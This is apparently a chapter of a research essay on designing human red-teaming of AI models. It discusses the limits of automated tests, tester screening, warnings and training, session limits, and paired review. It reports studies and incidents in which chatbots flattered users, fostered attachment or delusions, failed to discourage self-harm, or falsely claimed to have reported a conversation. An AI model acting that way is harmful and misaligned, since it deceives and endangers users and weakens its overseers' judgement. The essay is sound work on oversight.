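Whether a test needs a person depends mostly on how the messages can be written and the replies judged. If the lab can write the messages in advance or leave them to a program, and a program can judge the replies, no person needs to take part. If only the judging needs a person, someone can read the transcript afterwards. A test needs a live person when the next message depends on something in the last reply that a person would notice and a program would miss.

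Checking whether a model produces hate speech can be left to a script. The script can send thousands of requests, some of them disguised in code, while a second model scores the replies. Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that automated scoring works well for simple judgements like this one.

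When the same team checked an image generator for gender bias, they needed people only to review the output. They wrote prompts that mentioned, for example, a secretary and a boss without giving either a gender. They sent each prompt 50 times, which a script could have done, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

For a live test, the team played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm. A script can supply the opening message, but the tester then has to respond as a grieving person might and notice when a kindly worded reply feels cold or alarming.

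Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red-teaming should not be fully automated. People have to decide which risks matter, plan attacks on a whole product rather than on the model alone, and recognise kinds of harm that no benchmark measures yet. They also have to judge many of the results, because fields such as medicine need specialists, harm differs between cultures, and some questions depend on how people feel, such as whether a reply makes the reader uncomfortable.

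This argument rests on the team's experience, not on a comparison of human and automated testers, and AI judges have improved since. It also justifies less live exposure than it seems to, because a toxicologist or a native speaker of Tamil can apply their knowledge to a transcript. Only the point about feeling requires a person to take part in the conversation, and it applies to a small share of most test plans.

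### What automated tests miss

Red-teamers tend to distrust automated tools. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. Of the 15 red-teamers they asked, 11 had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

Some of that distrust is justified, because automated tests can make a model look safer than it is, for example when the simulated attacker stops attacking. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes an attacker that drifted from its objective in long conversations and took on the courteous tone of the model it was supposed to attack. The log of such a test shows many turns and no breach, which a hurried reader could mistake for resistance.

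Simulated ordinary users have a similar weakness. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model simulating a search system's user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8, and that rewording its instructions did not make it behave like them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users struggle to reproduce the friction that real people introduce, so evaluations that depend on them can be too optimistic. When a system fails them, real people get annoyed, make accusations and change their approach. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated and real users on these reactions, among other behaviour, and points out that automatic scores can also differ from people's judgements of whether a task succeeded.

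*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) found that model judges almost always repeat a verdict when simply asked again, but often reverse it when someone disputes it, especially by claiming that experts disagree. The study used older models, and newer ones may be harder to sway. A lab can avoid much of the problem by recording the judge's first verdict and sending any dispute to a person.

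This matters more when an automated test finds no failure than when it finds one. Anyone can confirm a failure by reading a working phishing email the test produced, but if the test produces nothing, the lab has learned little about what a persistent human would have obtained. Automated tests save people hours of rediscovering obvious failures, but they cannot show that a model is safe.

### Narrowing the channel

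When a test needs a live person, the lab can still limit what passes between the tester and the model. The proposals against superpersuasion described earlier include four such restrictions. Each removes a possible source of influence but also hides some failures.

Automated tests should come before human ones. If scripts and weaker models question a new model first, testers know roughly what to expect and engineers can fix the crudest problems. Even a model with a harmless task can surprise its developers. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day pilot of a chatbot that gave relationship advice. The researchers read the conversations, found that the chatbot sometimes escalated their emotional content, and changed its instructions before the main trial.

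Running automated tests first causes some delay and may narrow the human search, since testers who have read the results may look where the automation looked. Ren and colleagues interviewed a red-teamer who described a similar problem, saying that co-workers who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for faults along the same lines and became less creative. A lab could let half of its testers start without seeing the automated results.

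**Testing should use text before images, voice and video.** A tester can reread text, pause over it and show it to a colleague, and text carries no tone of voice. Ren and colleagues report that the mental toll was worst for people who worked with images and video. Text still carries risk, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people exchanged written messages with either an AI or a human persuader, and the AI was more persuasive.

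A lab that tests only text will miss failures. Microsoft's team tested one model that usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the same kind of instruction was written on an image. It therefore makes sense to restrict testing to text at first, but not permanently. Voice needs live testers more than most features do, because a lab can hardly tell from a transcript whether a warm voice makes people trust a model too much.

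**No memory of testers across sessions.** A model that remembers what a tester likes can flatter that tester more precisely. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students. They gave five models these histories, either in full or condensed into a memory profile, and asked for personal advice. With a memory profile, excessive agreement rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly in GPT 5.1. *PersistBench* (2026) found that turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in five models, though the models still failed about 30% of the time.

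Testers still remember earlier sessions after a lab wipes the model's memory. In the main trial of Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a version with a record of their earlier sessions, some used one with their answers to a long questionnaire, and some used one with no information about them. Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated exposure than on how much information the chatbot had. A no-memory rule may therefore reduce flattery but do little about attachment. To reduce attachment, a lab has to limit the exposure itself.

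The rule also hides every failure that depends on memory, including the attacks on long-term memory described earlier. Jain and colleagues warn that tests without any history may seriously underestimate sycophancy. They recorded each history once, with one model, and then gave it to other models, so nobody had to spend two weeks with each of the five models. A lab could test for these failures in the same way, using histories that its staff invent.

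Testers can hide personal details from the model by using neutral account names and an invented life story. The proposal would also have a weaker model paraphrase their messages, so that their writing style doesn't reveal anything about them. It is doubtful how much these measures help. Akbulut and colleagues cite research on political persuasion in which tailoring arguments to a person added little compared with the size and training of the model. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people facing a decision they knew nothing about. It concludes that people tend to defer to an AI assistant over an expert even when the assistant has no information about them. Testers' messages can also reveal personal details despite these precautions, and Jain and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer personality traits from a 15-turn conversation.

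Withholding real personal details is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and keeps a tester's divorce or debts out of the record. Having another model paraphrase the tester's messages has greater drawbacks, because many attacks depend on exact wording and the tester no longer knows what the model under test received. To learn how a model treats a user it has a lot of information about, the lab can give it a false profile.

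### Choosing testers

The plan for a designated staff would screen recruits' psychological history and that of their families, and would look for people low in neuroticism, the tendency to anxiety and low mood. It also suggests optionally choosing people with little or no online presence, so that a model has less from which to infer their psychology. The motive is reasonable, since some people must be easier to sway or hurt than others, but identifying them is difficult.

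No established test predicts which professionals a model will sway. Even a fairly good one would reject many suitable people, because the vulnerable are probably a minority. Suppose that 10 of 200 applicants are vulnerable, and that a test identifies 60% of them but also flags 20% of everyone else. It rejects 6 vulnerable applicants and 38 suitable ones. Of the 156 who pass, 4 are vulnerable, so the test cuts the risk of choosing a vulnerable tester by about half, from 5% to 2.6%, but about six of every seven people it rejects are suitable. A real test might do worse, and managers who trusted it might relax protections that work for everybody.

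Knowledge of AI cannot replace such a test. In Yazan's experiment, people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied more on the assistant, although they did not trust it more.

Employment law also restricts this kind of screening. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking about disabilities, including psychiatric ones, before making a conditional job offer. Medical questions to existing staff must be job-related and consistent with business necessity, which would be hard to show for the planned rescreening every few months. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act treats family medical history as genetic information and forbids employers to request it, with narrow exceptions, so the question about family history would probably be unlawful. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 restricts health questions before a job offer.

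Selecting testers with a small online profile would require searching through applicants' private lives, and would exclude most people who publish research or campaign for a cause. The lab would also have to store notes on each tester's psychological weak points, which would be especially useful to a manipulative system that gained access to them.

The most practical objection is that screening could make the testing worse, because red-teaming benefits from testers who notice different problems. Someone who has lived through depression or a controlling relationship may be the first to see what is wrong with a chatbot's reply to a desperate user, but the health criteria would tend to exclude that person. The plan would still provide some variety by favouring testers with unusual backgrounds and pairing people who differ.

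Letting testers opt out of topics avoids most of these problems. The lab lists the material in each test, such as sexual violence or suicide, and testers can decline any of it without giving a reason. They know more about their own history than a questionnaire could establish, and they don't have to disclose a diagnosis. But opt-outs protect against distress much better than against manipulation, because people can more easily name a topic that upsets them than a kind of flattery that works on them.

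Opt-outs can also move the harm to someone else. One of only two women whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said that mostly men had at first checked AI-generated pornography in her team. Men who objected left or moved to other work, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they regarded as more "stable" and less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one workplace, but wherever the amount of work stays the same, every refusal adds to the load of those less able to refuse. A lab that offers opt-outs should record who ends up with the declined topics, and use scripts to do more of that work.

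### Consent and warnings

Consent forms for this work usually focus on disturbing content. Testers who will spend weeks interacting with a model live should also be told that it may flatter them, plead with them or claim to suffer, that their judgement of it may shift without their noticing, and that nobody knows how likely this is. They should be told who will read the transcripts and that a second reader may overrule them. The form also has to explain how to stop and how stopping will affect their pay or standing, since employees may not feel free to refuse.

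Naming manipulation in the form is a matter of honesty, and it may also protect people directly. Four trials from 2026 tested whether warnings make people harder for an AI to steer:

- Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, studied 3,208 Americans in two experiments. Before a political conversation with a model that had instructions to change their minds, some participants read a few sentences explaining that models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively.
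- Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a label stating that the content was AI-generated. Others saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose.
- Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave 488 people an adviser with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an interface flagged manipulative replies during the conversation and explained the tactic and the incentive behind it.
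- Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, most of them with a chatbot's help. In some conditions the chatbot pushed a randomly chosen fifth of the catalogue. One group received a warning about this and saw "Sponsored" labels on the books.

| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| Short general warning, with or without the direction of the argument (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% less change of attitude |
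| "AI-generated" label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Shift of 13.1 points out of 100, against 12.6 without a label |
| The same label plus intent and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Shift of 6.3 points |
| Flags during the conversation (Smith and colleagues) | 78% less shift towards the hidden objective |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels (Salvi and colleagues) | 55.5% chose a promoted book, against 61.2% without them (not a significant difference) |

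The label probably failed because nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial realised that they were talking to an AI, whether or not they saw the label. This is a reason to expect less from warnings in a lab, where testers already know that a model might manipulate them. But Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between the general warning and one that also disclosed which way the model would argue. This is encouraging because a lab rarely knows a model's aim.

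The shopping result deserves more attention from labs than its subject suggests, because a tester deciding which of many leads to follow is in some ways more like a reader choosing from a catalogue than a citizen with an opinion on housing. The participants had no strong reason to prefer one book over another, and knowing about the promotion did not give them one. Similarly, a tester who knows that a model may steer the conversation still has to choose the next question, and the model's suggestion may be as good as any. A list of questions written before the session would help more than a warning.

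These trials also don't show that warned people judge better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the participants who resisted it may have resisted good reasons. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI, which suggests that their warning did not cause blanket suspicion. But neither trial tested whether people could still tell a sound argument from a bad one, which an independent tester has to do.

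Live flags had the largest effect, although the trials differ too much for a strict ranking. Smith and colleagues first tried their interface on 12 people, who found labels attached to individual messages useful and mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat. One said that before the labels appeared they had "the feeling that it was trying to push me ...". In a lab, perhaps nobody will know the hidden incentive that such an interface is supposed to reveal. Manipulative phrases were also a poor guide to influence in the DeepMind studies, so testers should not assume that an unflagged reply is safe.

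### Training, and how fast it fades

Participants in the two political trials gave their final opinions straight after a short conversation, so the trials don't show how long a warning's effect lasts. The best evidence on how the effect fades comes from research on inoculation, which is training that warns people about manipulation and shows them weakened examples to practise on. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. It gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between the trained and untrained groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

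A text that prepared readers for false claims about climate science had an effect of 0.74 immediately, 0.38 after about eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. People who read it again at around day eight showed an effect of 0.48 on day 29, which was not significantly different from the 0.28 for those who did not reread it. An online game in which players produce misinformation had an initial effect of 0.78, but after nine days this had dropped to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant.

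People's memory of the training predicted how long its benefit lasted more accurately than their motivation did. The second reading improved memory but did not change motivation. A lab that trains testers once, before a month of work, should therefore expect much of the benefit to be gone by the second week. Short refreshers on the content would probably help more than reminders to stay alert. These conclusions extrapolate from misinformation to conversation, and nobody has measured how quickly the benefit fades in testers.

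Teaching testers to recognise a manipulation tactic may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which training against emotional manipulation helped people identify the technique, but helped them tell true from false only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy. It adds that most such evidence comes from static media, so the benefit may not carry over to a conversation that mixes helpful and manipulative turns. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports that similar training, tested on 3,881 people, did not work in a realistic feed, where posts compete for attention. Testers in a long session also have other tasks competing for their attention.

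Training for testers should resemble the job. Trainees could talk to a model instructed to win a lenient verdict, write their verdict, and then go through the transcript with a colleague to find the point where their questions changed. Some conversations should be with an honest model that makes good arguments, because otherwise trainees can score well by rejecting everything.

### What prisons teach their staff

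Prison services have long faced a similar problem, because officers spend years in daily conversation with people who have plenty of time to study them and something to gain. Many services teach recruits about conditioning, in which a prisoner gradually leads a member of staff to break rules. *Games Criminals Play* (1981), a handbook by Bud Allen and Diana Bosta that American prison trainers have widely used, describes the usual course. The prisoner watches the staff and picks someone who seems lonely or lax, then makes trivial requests to find out which rules that person will bend. Next the prisoner offers praise and sympathy, and hints that the two of them understand each other better than management does. Eventually the prisoner uses the small breaches as leverage to get something serious.

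A 2015 escape from the Clinton prison in New York followed much of this pattern. Richard Matt, a prisoner who painted, gave pictures to an officer and received favours in return. The officer later carried in a package of frozen meat for him. A civilian supervisor in the prison's tailor shop, who had also grown close to Matt, had hidden hacksaw blades in it. The officer, who had got used to doing small things for Matt, said he had not known about the blades.

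The most useful part of this training for testers is its emphasis on the first small breach, which is much easier to report the same day than after ten more. It might be leaving an exchange out of the log, confiding in the model about a family problem, or dropping a hostile question because the conversation was going well. Some of these can be legitimate techniques, since a tester may need to build rapport to find out how a model uses it. Testers should therefore write each one down and tell a colleague the same day, with no penalty for reporting it.

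The comparison has limits. A prisoner who conditions an officer has a motive, but a sycophantic model may not, so testers who watch only for a motive may miss the drift. The support for the training is also mostly practical experience and case histories like Matt's, which show that gradual manipulation happens and roughly how it proceeds. Cases that come to light after something has gone wrong cannot show that the training prevents manipulation, because that would require comparing trained with untrained staff.

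## Limiting sessions and total exposure

The effects of training fade, and wiping a model's memory may do little to stop a tester from growing attached to it. A lab can also limit how fast testers send messages, how long each session lasts, how many live hours they work in a day or week, and how much total contact they have with one model. These limits protect against different things. Breaks every half hour, for example, may keep a tester well rested but not prevent them from becoming strongly attached to the model over two months.

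| Limit | Main risk it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Message rate | One-sided evidence arriving faster than the tester can check it | The total evidence in a test with a fixed number of messages |
| Length of one session | Fatigue and lapses of attention | Attachment that grows over many short sessions |
| Live hours per day or week | Distress and exhaustion | A slow change of view over months |
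| Total contact with one model | Attachment and accumulated one-sided evidence | A single exhausting or upsetting day |

### Fatigue and breaks

The evidence on session length goes back to 1948, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps and missed more of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and comes earlier in harder tasks.

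Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see it as well as before but become reluctant to report anything doubtful. They may also stop looking. A lab could counter reluctance by requiring testers to flag every borderline reply, but this would not help testers who no longer notice those replies.

*Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* points out that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and undemanding, and questions how far the results apply to places such as offices. Testing a model is usually more interesting than watching a pointer, so an absorbed tester may stay alert for longer than Mackworth's subjects did. But the tester may focus on the conversation and forget the test plan, a different problem that these experiments did not measure.

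There is better evidence that breaks improve wellbeing than that they improve judgement. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples, with 2,335 participants, to estimate the effect of breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks slightly reduced fatigue (d = 0.35) and slightly increased vigour (d = 0.36). They did not significantly improve performance overall (d = 0.16), and after cognitive tasks the estimate was slightly below zero (d = −0.09). Performance improved more with longer breaks, and the researchers suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from highly draining work.

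A tester can therefore feel better after a five-minute break without judging any better, so asking testers whether they feel ready to continue is a weak check. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a randomised study in which surgeons who took several short breaks during a three-hour operation reported less fatigue afterwards. This is a good reason to give testers breaks, but it is little evidence of how well they would notice a misleading reply.

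### Weeks of conversation

The best evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports a UK trial with 2,028 adults. The researchers altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to produce five versions that acted anywhere from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Each participant talked with one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

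The researchers measured attachment partly by asking how sad participants felt when conversations ended. Averaged over all the versions, this sadness rose by 1.92 points a week on a 100-point scale, and it rose faster with warmer models. The increase came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants also found the warm versions less engaging as the month went on. About 23% of participants wanted the model more over time while liking it less. A lab that asks its testers whether they still enjoy the sessions would miss this.

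After a month, people who had used the warm versions also scored 4.93 points higher than users of the cold versions on a scale of belief that AI is actually conscious, although most participants still did not believe it. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.88 points and not significant. This suggests that repeated contact matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-conversation group, so this comparison is less rigorous than the one between warm and cold versions.

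On a scale from tool to friend, users of the warm versions rated their model 14.48 points closer to a friend than users of the cold versions did. Participants seem to have formed these views within the first week, and the views then stayed fairly stable. A limit on total contact that starts in the third week would be too late to prevent this change.

MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that people who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. The regression coefficients were small, at 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale and 0.10 for dependence on a five-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation,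 but participants decided how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. Impersonal topics did not seem to protect heavy users, since dependence rose more steeply with time in those conversations than in open-ended ones. Testers who keep to work topics may therefore still become attached to the model.

Participants in both trials had far less contact with a chatbot than a tester has. Those in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. Even the heaviest user, at 27.65 minutes a day, spent only about 13 hours with the chatbot, which a full-time tester could exceed in two days. Neither trial can show whether the effects would keep growing or level off at a tester's level of exposure. Unlike the participants, testers also have a professional reason to stay emotionally detached.

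Limits on hours per day have a precedent in content moderation. In 2018, Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, announced that contract moderators would spend no more than four hours a day on disturbing videos. A former moderator alleged in a 2020 lawsuit that moderators regularly exceeded this limit because of understaffing. Industry guidance for staff who review images of child abuse also advises limiting their exposure. These limits appear to rest on managers' and clinicians' judgement, and no published trial seems to compare moderators working under different daily limits. They also count only time spent on disturbing material, so they would not restrict a tester who has pleasant conversations with a model all day.

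### How models change in long conversations

If a conversation has to end when the tester's time is up, the time limit also restricts what the test can find. In the best-known example, from February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot talked with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose for about two hours, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) notes that the troubling material appeared late in the session, and that Microsoft acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone. The company limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, then began to relax the limits within days. The cap was a sensible way to protect the public, but a tester working under it before release would probably have missed the failure.

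Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) later measured the effect of conversation length more carefully in *DelusionEval*. They took excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 of the 19 harmed chatbot users described earlier and had current models reply to each user message. For GPT-5.4, they also added earlier messages from the same conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the added messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them.

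A long history might have this effect only because it contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. To test this, the researchers fitted a regression that controlled for how often the earlier replies showed the same behaviour. Every 100 added messages still raised the rate of relationship-building behaviour, such as declarations of affection, by about 6 percentage points, and the rate of delusional content by about 4. The model also discouraged harm less often, by about 4 points. Sycophancy did not clearly change. These results cover one model, and the self-harm excerpts came from only six people. Most of the earlier replies came from other models, chiefly GPT-4o.

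Some models become riskier as a conversation grows, while others become more cautious. For *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher held a 116-turn conversation with an earlier version of GPT-5, playing a vulnerable man who gradually came to believe that reality was a simulation. The team gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by worrying messages such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with the full conversation. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did more to challenge the delusion and direct the man to help as the history grew.

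A short test could therefore have made GPT-4o look safer than it was and understated how well Claude Opus 4.5 handled a long crisis. The study used a single invented conversation and mostly one reply per prompt, and developers have since released newer models. Morrin describes a similar difference between two versions of GPT-5. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the August 2025 version's replies about suicide and self-harm got worse as conversations grew longer, while the October version's remained more stable.

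Long sessions may also affect the tester and the model at the same time. If a model becomes more affectionate with every hundred messages, a tester who works without a break will read its most affectionate replies when most tired. This is speculative, because the conversations in these studies were with people who were delusional or pretending to be, and a model may respond differently to a tester's hostile questions.

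### Limiting the person and not the conversation

A lab can limit the tester's exposure without shortening the conversation by splitting it across sessions. A text model processes each new message together with the conversation so far, so the tester can stop after message 40 and send message 41 the next morning, and the model will have the same history as if no time had passed. This does not work for a live voice call, or for an agent that keeps working in the background. A system that timestamps each message may also respond differently after a long gap.

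The lab can also start the tester deep in a conversation by supplying a recorded history, as Moore and Nicholls and their colleagues did. This saves many hours of live conversation, but the model may behave differently than it would in a real one. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o on excerpts that came mostly from GPT-4o conversations, 35.5% of its replies were sycophantic, compared with 62.2% of the original replies. They expected a drop because they had selected especially harmful conversations, but they suggest that missing memory or system instructions may also have contributed. Even if a model behaves well after a recorded history, a tester should still hold at least a few full conversations with it.

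The plan for a designated staff described earlier appears to be the only published proposal with specific numbers for labs. It suggests at most one message every four minutes and an hour's break after each hour of interaction. These numbers are based on the author's judgement, not on measurements. The hour-long session is longer than the half hour after which Mackworth's subjects began to miss signals, but the break is also much longer than those in the meta-analysis. The four-minute gap gives testers time to check a claim or write down the reply they expect, but nobody seems to have tested whether it protects their judgement.

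Suppose a test needs 200 messages. At 15 messages an hour, it takes about 13.3 live hours. One tester who works alternate hours has four live hours in an eight-hour day and sends 60 messages, so the test finishes on the fourth day. Two testers who alternate can together send 120 messages a day and finish on the second day.

| Arrangement | Live hours per tester | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| One tester, one message a minute, no breaks | 3.3 | Less than 1 |
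| One tester, 15 messages an hour, alternate hours | 13.3 | 4 |
| Two testers who alternate, 15 messages an hour | About 6.7 | 2 |

The slower rate quadruples the live hours. The extra time may be worthwhile if testers spend each four-minute gap with the chat window closed, checking what the model wrote. If they spend it rereading the model's compliments, the slower rate exposes them to the model for ten more hours. A rate limit therefore needs a rule about what testers do between messages.

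The rate limit also doesn't reduce the number of replies. In the earlier calculation of selective evidence, a trusting tester passes 50% confidence in a false claim at the 26th supportive reply, which would arrive during the second live hour under this plan. Having two testers helps less than it appears to in the table. It halves each tester's live exposure, but both still see all 200 replies, because each has to read the other's part of the conversation before continuing it. The way they hand over the conversation therefore matters a great deal.

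A model's claims can also persuade someone who only reads the transcript. Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT over 300 hours and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. When he began to doubt it, the chatbot falsely told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later read the chats. He correctly understood that the system could not do this, but found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether that had changed. Adler was right to ask someone who could check, and a lab should make this just as easy for people who read its transcripts. It should also count long hours of reading towards a tester's total contact with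 a model, even if they count for less than live hours.

### How limits fail

People get round limits for ordinary reasons, and some of these leave traces in the logs.

| Cause | Possible sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| Off-the-clock chats | Logins outside working hours, or a session that begins with references to exchanges missing from the record |
| Release deadlines | Shorter breaks and longer sessions across the whole team in the same week |
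| Pay by output | Messages sent the moment the rate limit allows, many of them near-copies of an attack that already worked |
| Absorption | One tester repeatedly overrunning with one model, with shorter gaps between messages and less connection to the test plan |

These signs are reasons to ask questions, but none of them proves anything, since a tester may have worked out a complete attack outside the session.

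The lab is responsible for deadlines and pay. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Luke Nicholls said that developers are under pressure to release models quickly, and that not all of them make time for this kind of testing. If a test takes one tester four days and the schedule allows two, the tester will skip breaks unless the lab adds a second tester or postpones the release. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush but gives testers a reason to stretch a session, so the limit on hours still has to apply.

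Testers who are absorbed in a conversation are poorly placed to enforce their own time limits. Nicholls and colleagues point out that, in real chat logs, conversations tended to continue much longer after mutual expressions of attachment and claims of sentience. The sessions most likely to overrun may therefore be those in which a limit matters most. Mackworth's subjects did no better when someone urged them to pay attention, so reminders may not be enough. Software that stops accepting messages when the hour is up would be more reliable. It could interrupt a promising attack, but in a text conversation testers can usually resume the attack after the break. If a test can't wait, a colleague can approve a short extension and record why.

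Chats outside work are the hardest to detect because a tester's personal account leaves nothing in the lab's logs. Many testers will use the same company's chatbot at home for tasks like planning a holiday, and a total ban would mostly lead them to hide it. It is more practical to bar them from continuing a test at home and to ask them to report, without penalty, other long conversations with the tested model or closely related models, so that the lab can count those hours too.

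## Pairing testers and rotating them

Time limits control how much of a model one tester sees, but they don't help a tester who has gradually begun to phrase hostile questions more gently without noticing. A colleague might notice, so a lab can put a second person on the same test (pairing) or hand the test to someone else after a while (rotation). Both measures take staff time, and a badly arranged pair can sign a report after giving it less scrutiny than one careful person would have.

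### Three ways to pair testers

In the most familiar arrangement, two people share one conversation. One types while the other follows the test plan, keeps the log and watches the clock, like the coach in a crisis negotiation. The partner can immediately point out that the tester has skipped a question or accepted a refusal too easily, and can take over if the material becomes upsetting. But both people read the same flattering replies as they arrive, and the arrangement doubles the total time the lab's staff are exposed to the model in live conversation.

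The designated-staff plan described earlier suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the two people are not allowed to talk to each other and one of them, the approver, must clear each of the model's replies before the other sees it. A lab could also have the approver check outgoing messages. The approver would compare each of the tester's messages with the test plan before releasing it, then read the model's reply and either pass it on or hold it and record why.

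An approver can stop a threat, a suspicious link or a request to continue the conversation elsewhere. Gradual influence is harder to stop, because no single reply looks worth blocking. The approver would probably have passed all 40 supportive replies in the earlier calculation. Approvers also read everything the model writes before anyone has screened it. Approving one harmless message after another is monotonous, and Mackworth's subjects got worse at this kind of watching within half an hour. Approvers may therefore need shorter shifts than testers. When an approver holds a reply, the conversation has to stop or restart from an earlier point, since the tester can't answer a message they haven't seen.

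In the third arrangement, one tester talks to the model alone, and a second person later reads and judges the transcript without knowing the tester's verdict. The reader has no rapport with the model, can read when rested, and can see the whole conversation at once. That makes it easier to find planned questions the tester never asked, or the point where the tone changed. But this arrangement protects the findings more than it protects the tester, who has already spent hours with the model by then. The reader also can't see anything outside the transcript, such as a conversation the tester continued at home.

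The table uses the 200-message test from the previous section, which takes 13.3 live hours at one message every four minutes. It assumes that checking or reading one exchange takes a minute.

| Arrangement | What it catches best | Second person's time | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people at one conversation | Skipped questions, overruns and distress, while someone can still act | 13.3 live hours | Training a new tester, or testing voice or upsetting material |
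| Approver | A single dangerous message | 3.3 hours of checking, spread over 13.3 hours on call | First human contact with a model that behaved aggressively in automated tests |
| Second reader | Gradual drift and one-sided evidence | 3.3 hours, at any time | Most other tests, and any finding that could affect a release |

A lab that puts two people at one conversation still needs a second reader for important findings, because both partners took part.

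### Why independence matters more than headcount

Suppose two people each miss 30% of manipulations. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them. But their errors may be correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one person's mistake doesn't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistakes. If two people share a miss rate *p* and their errors have a correlation *r*, the chance that both miss a manipulation is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.5, both people in this example miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of manipulations.

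| Correlation between errors | Both miss | Chance that the second person misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

Adding more people helps little. Suppose something affects everyone the same way half the time, so they all catch the manipulation or all miss it, and they err independently the rest of the time. The correlation between any two people is again 0.5. Three people would all miss the manipulation 16.4% of the time, and ten people would all miss it 15% of the time. Two independent people would both miss it less often than those ten.

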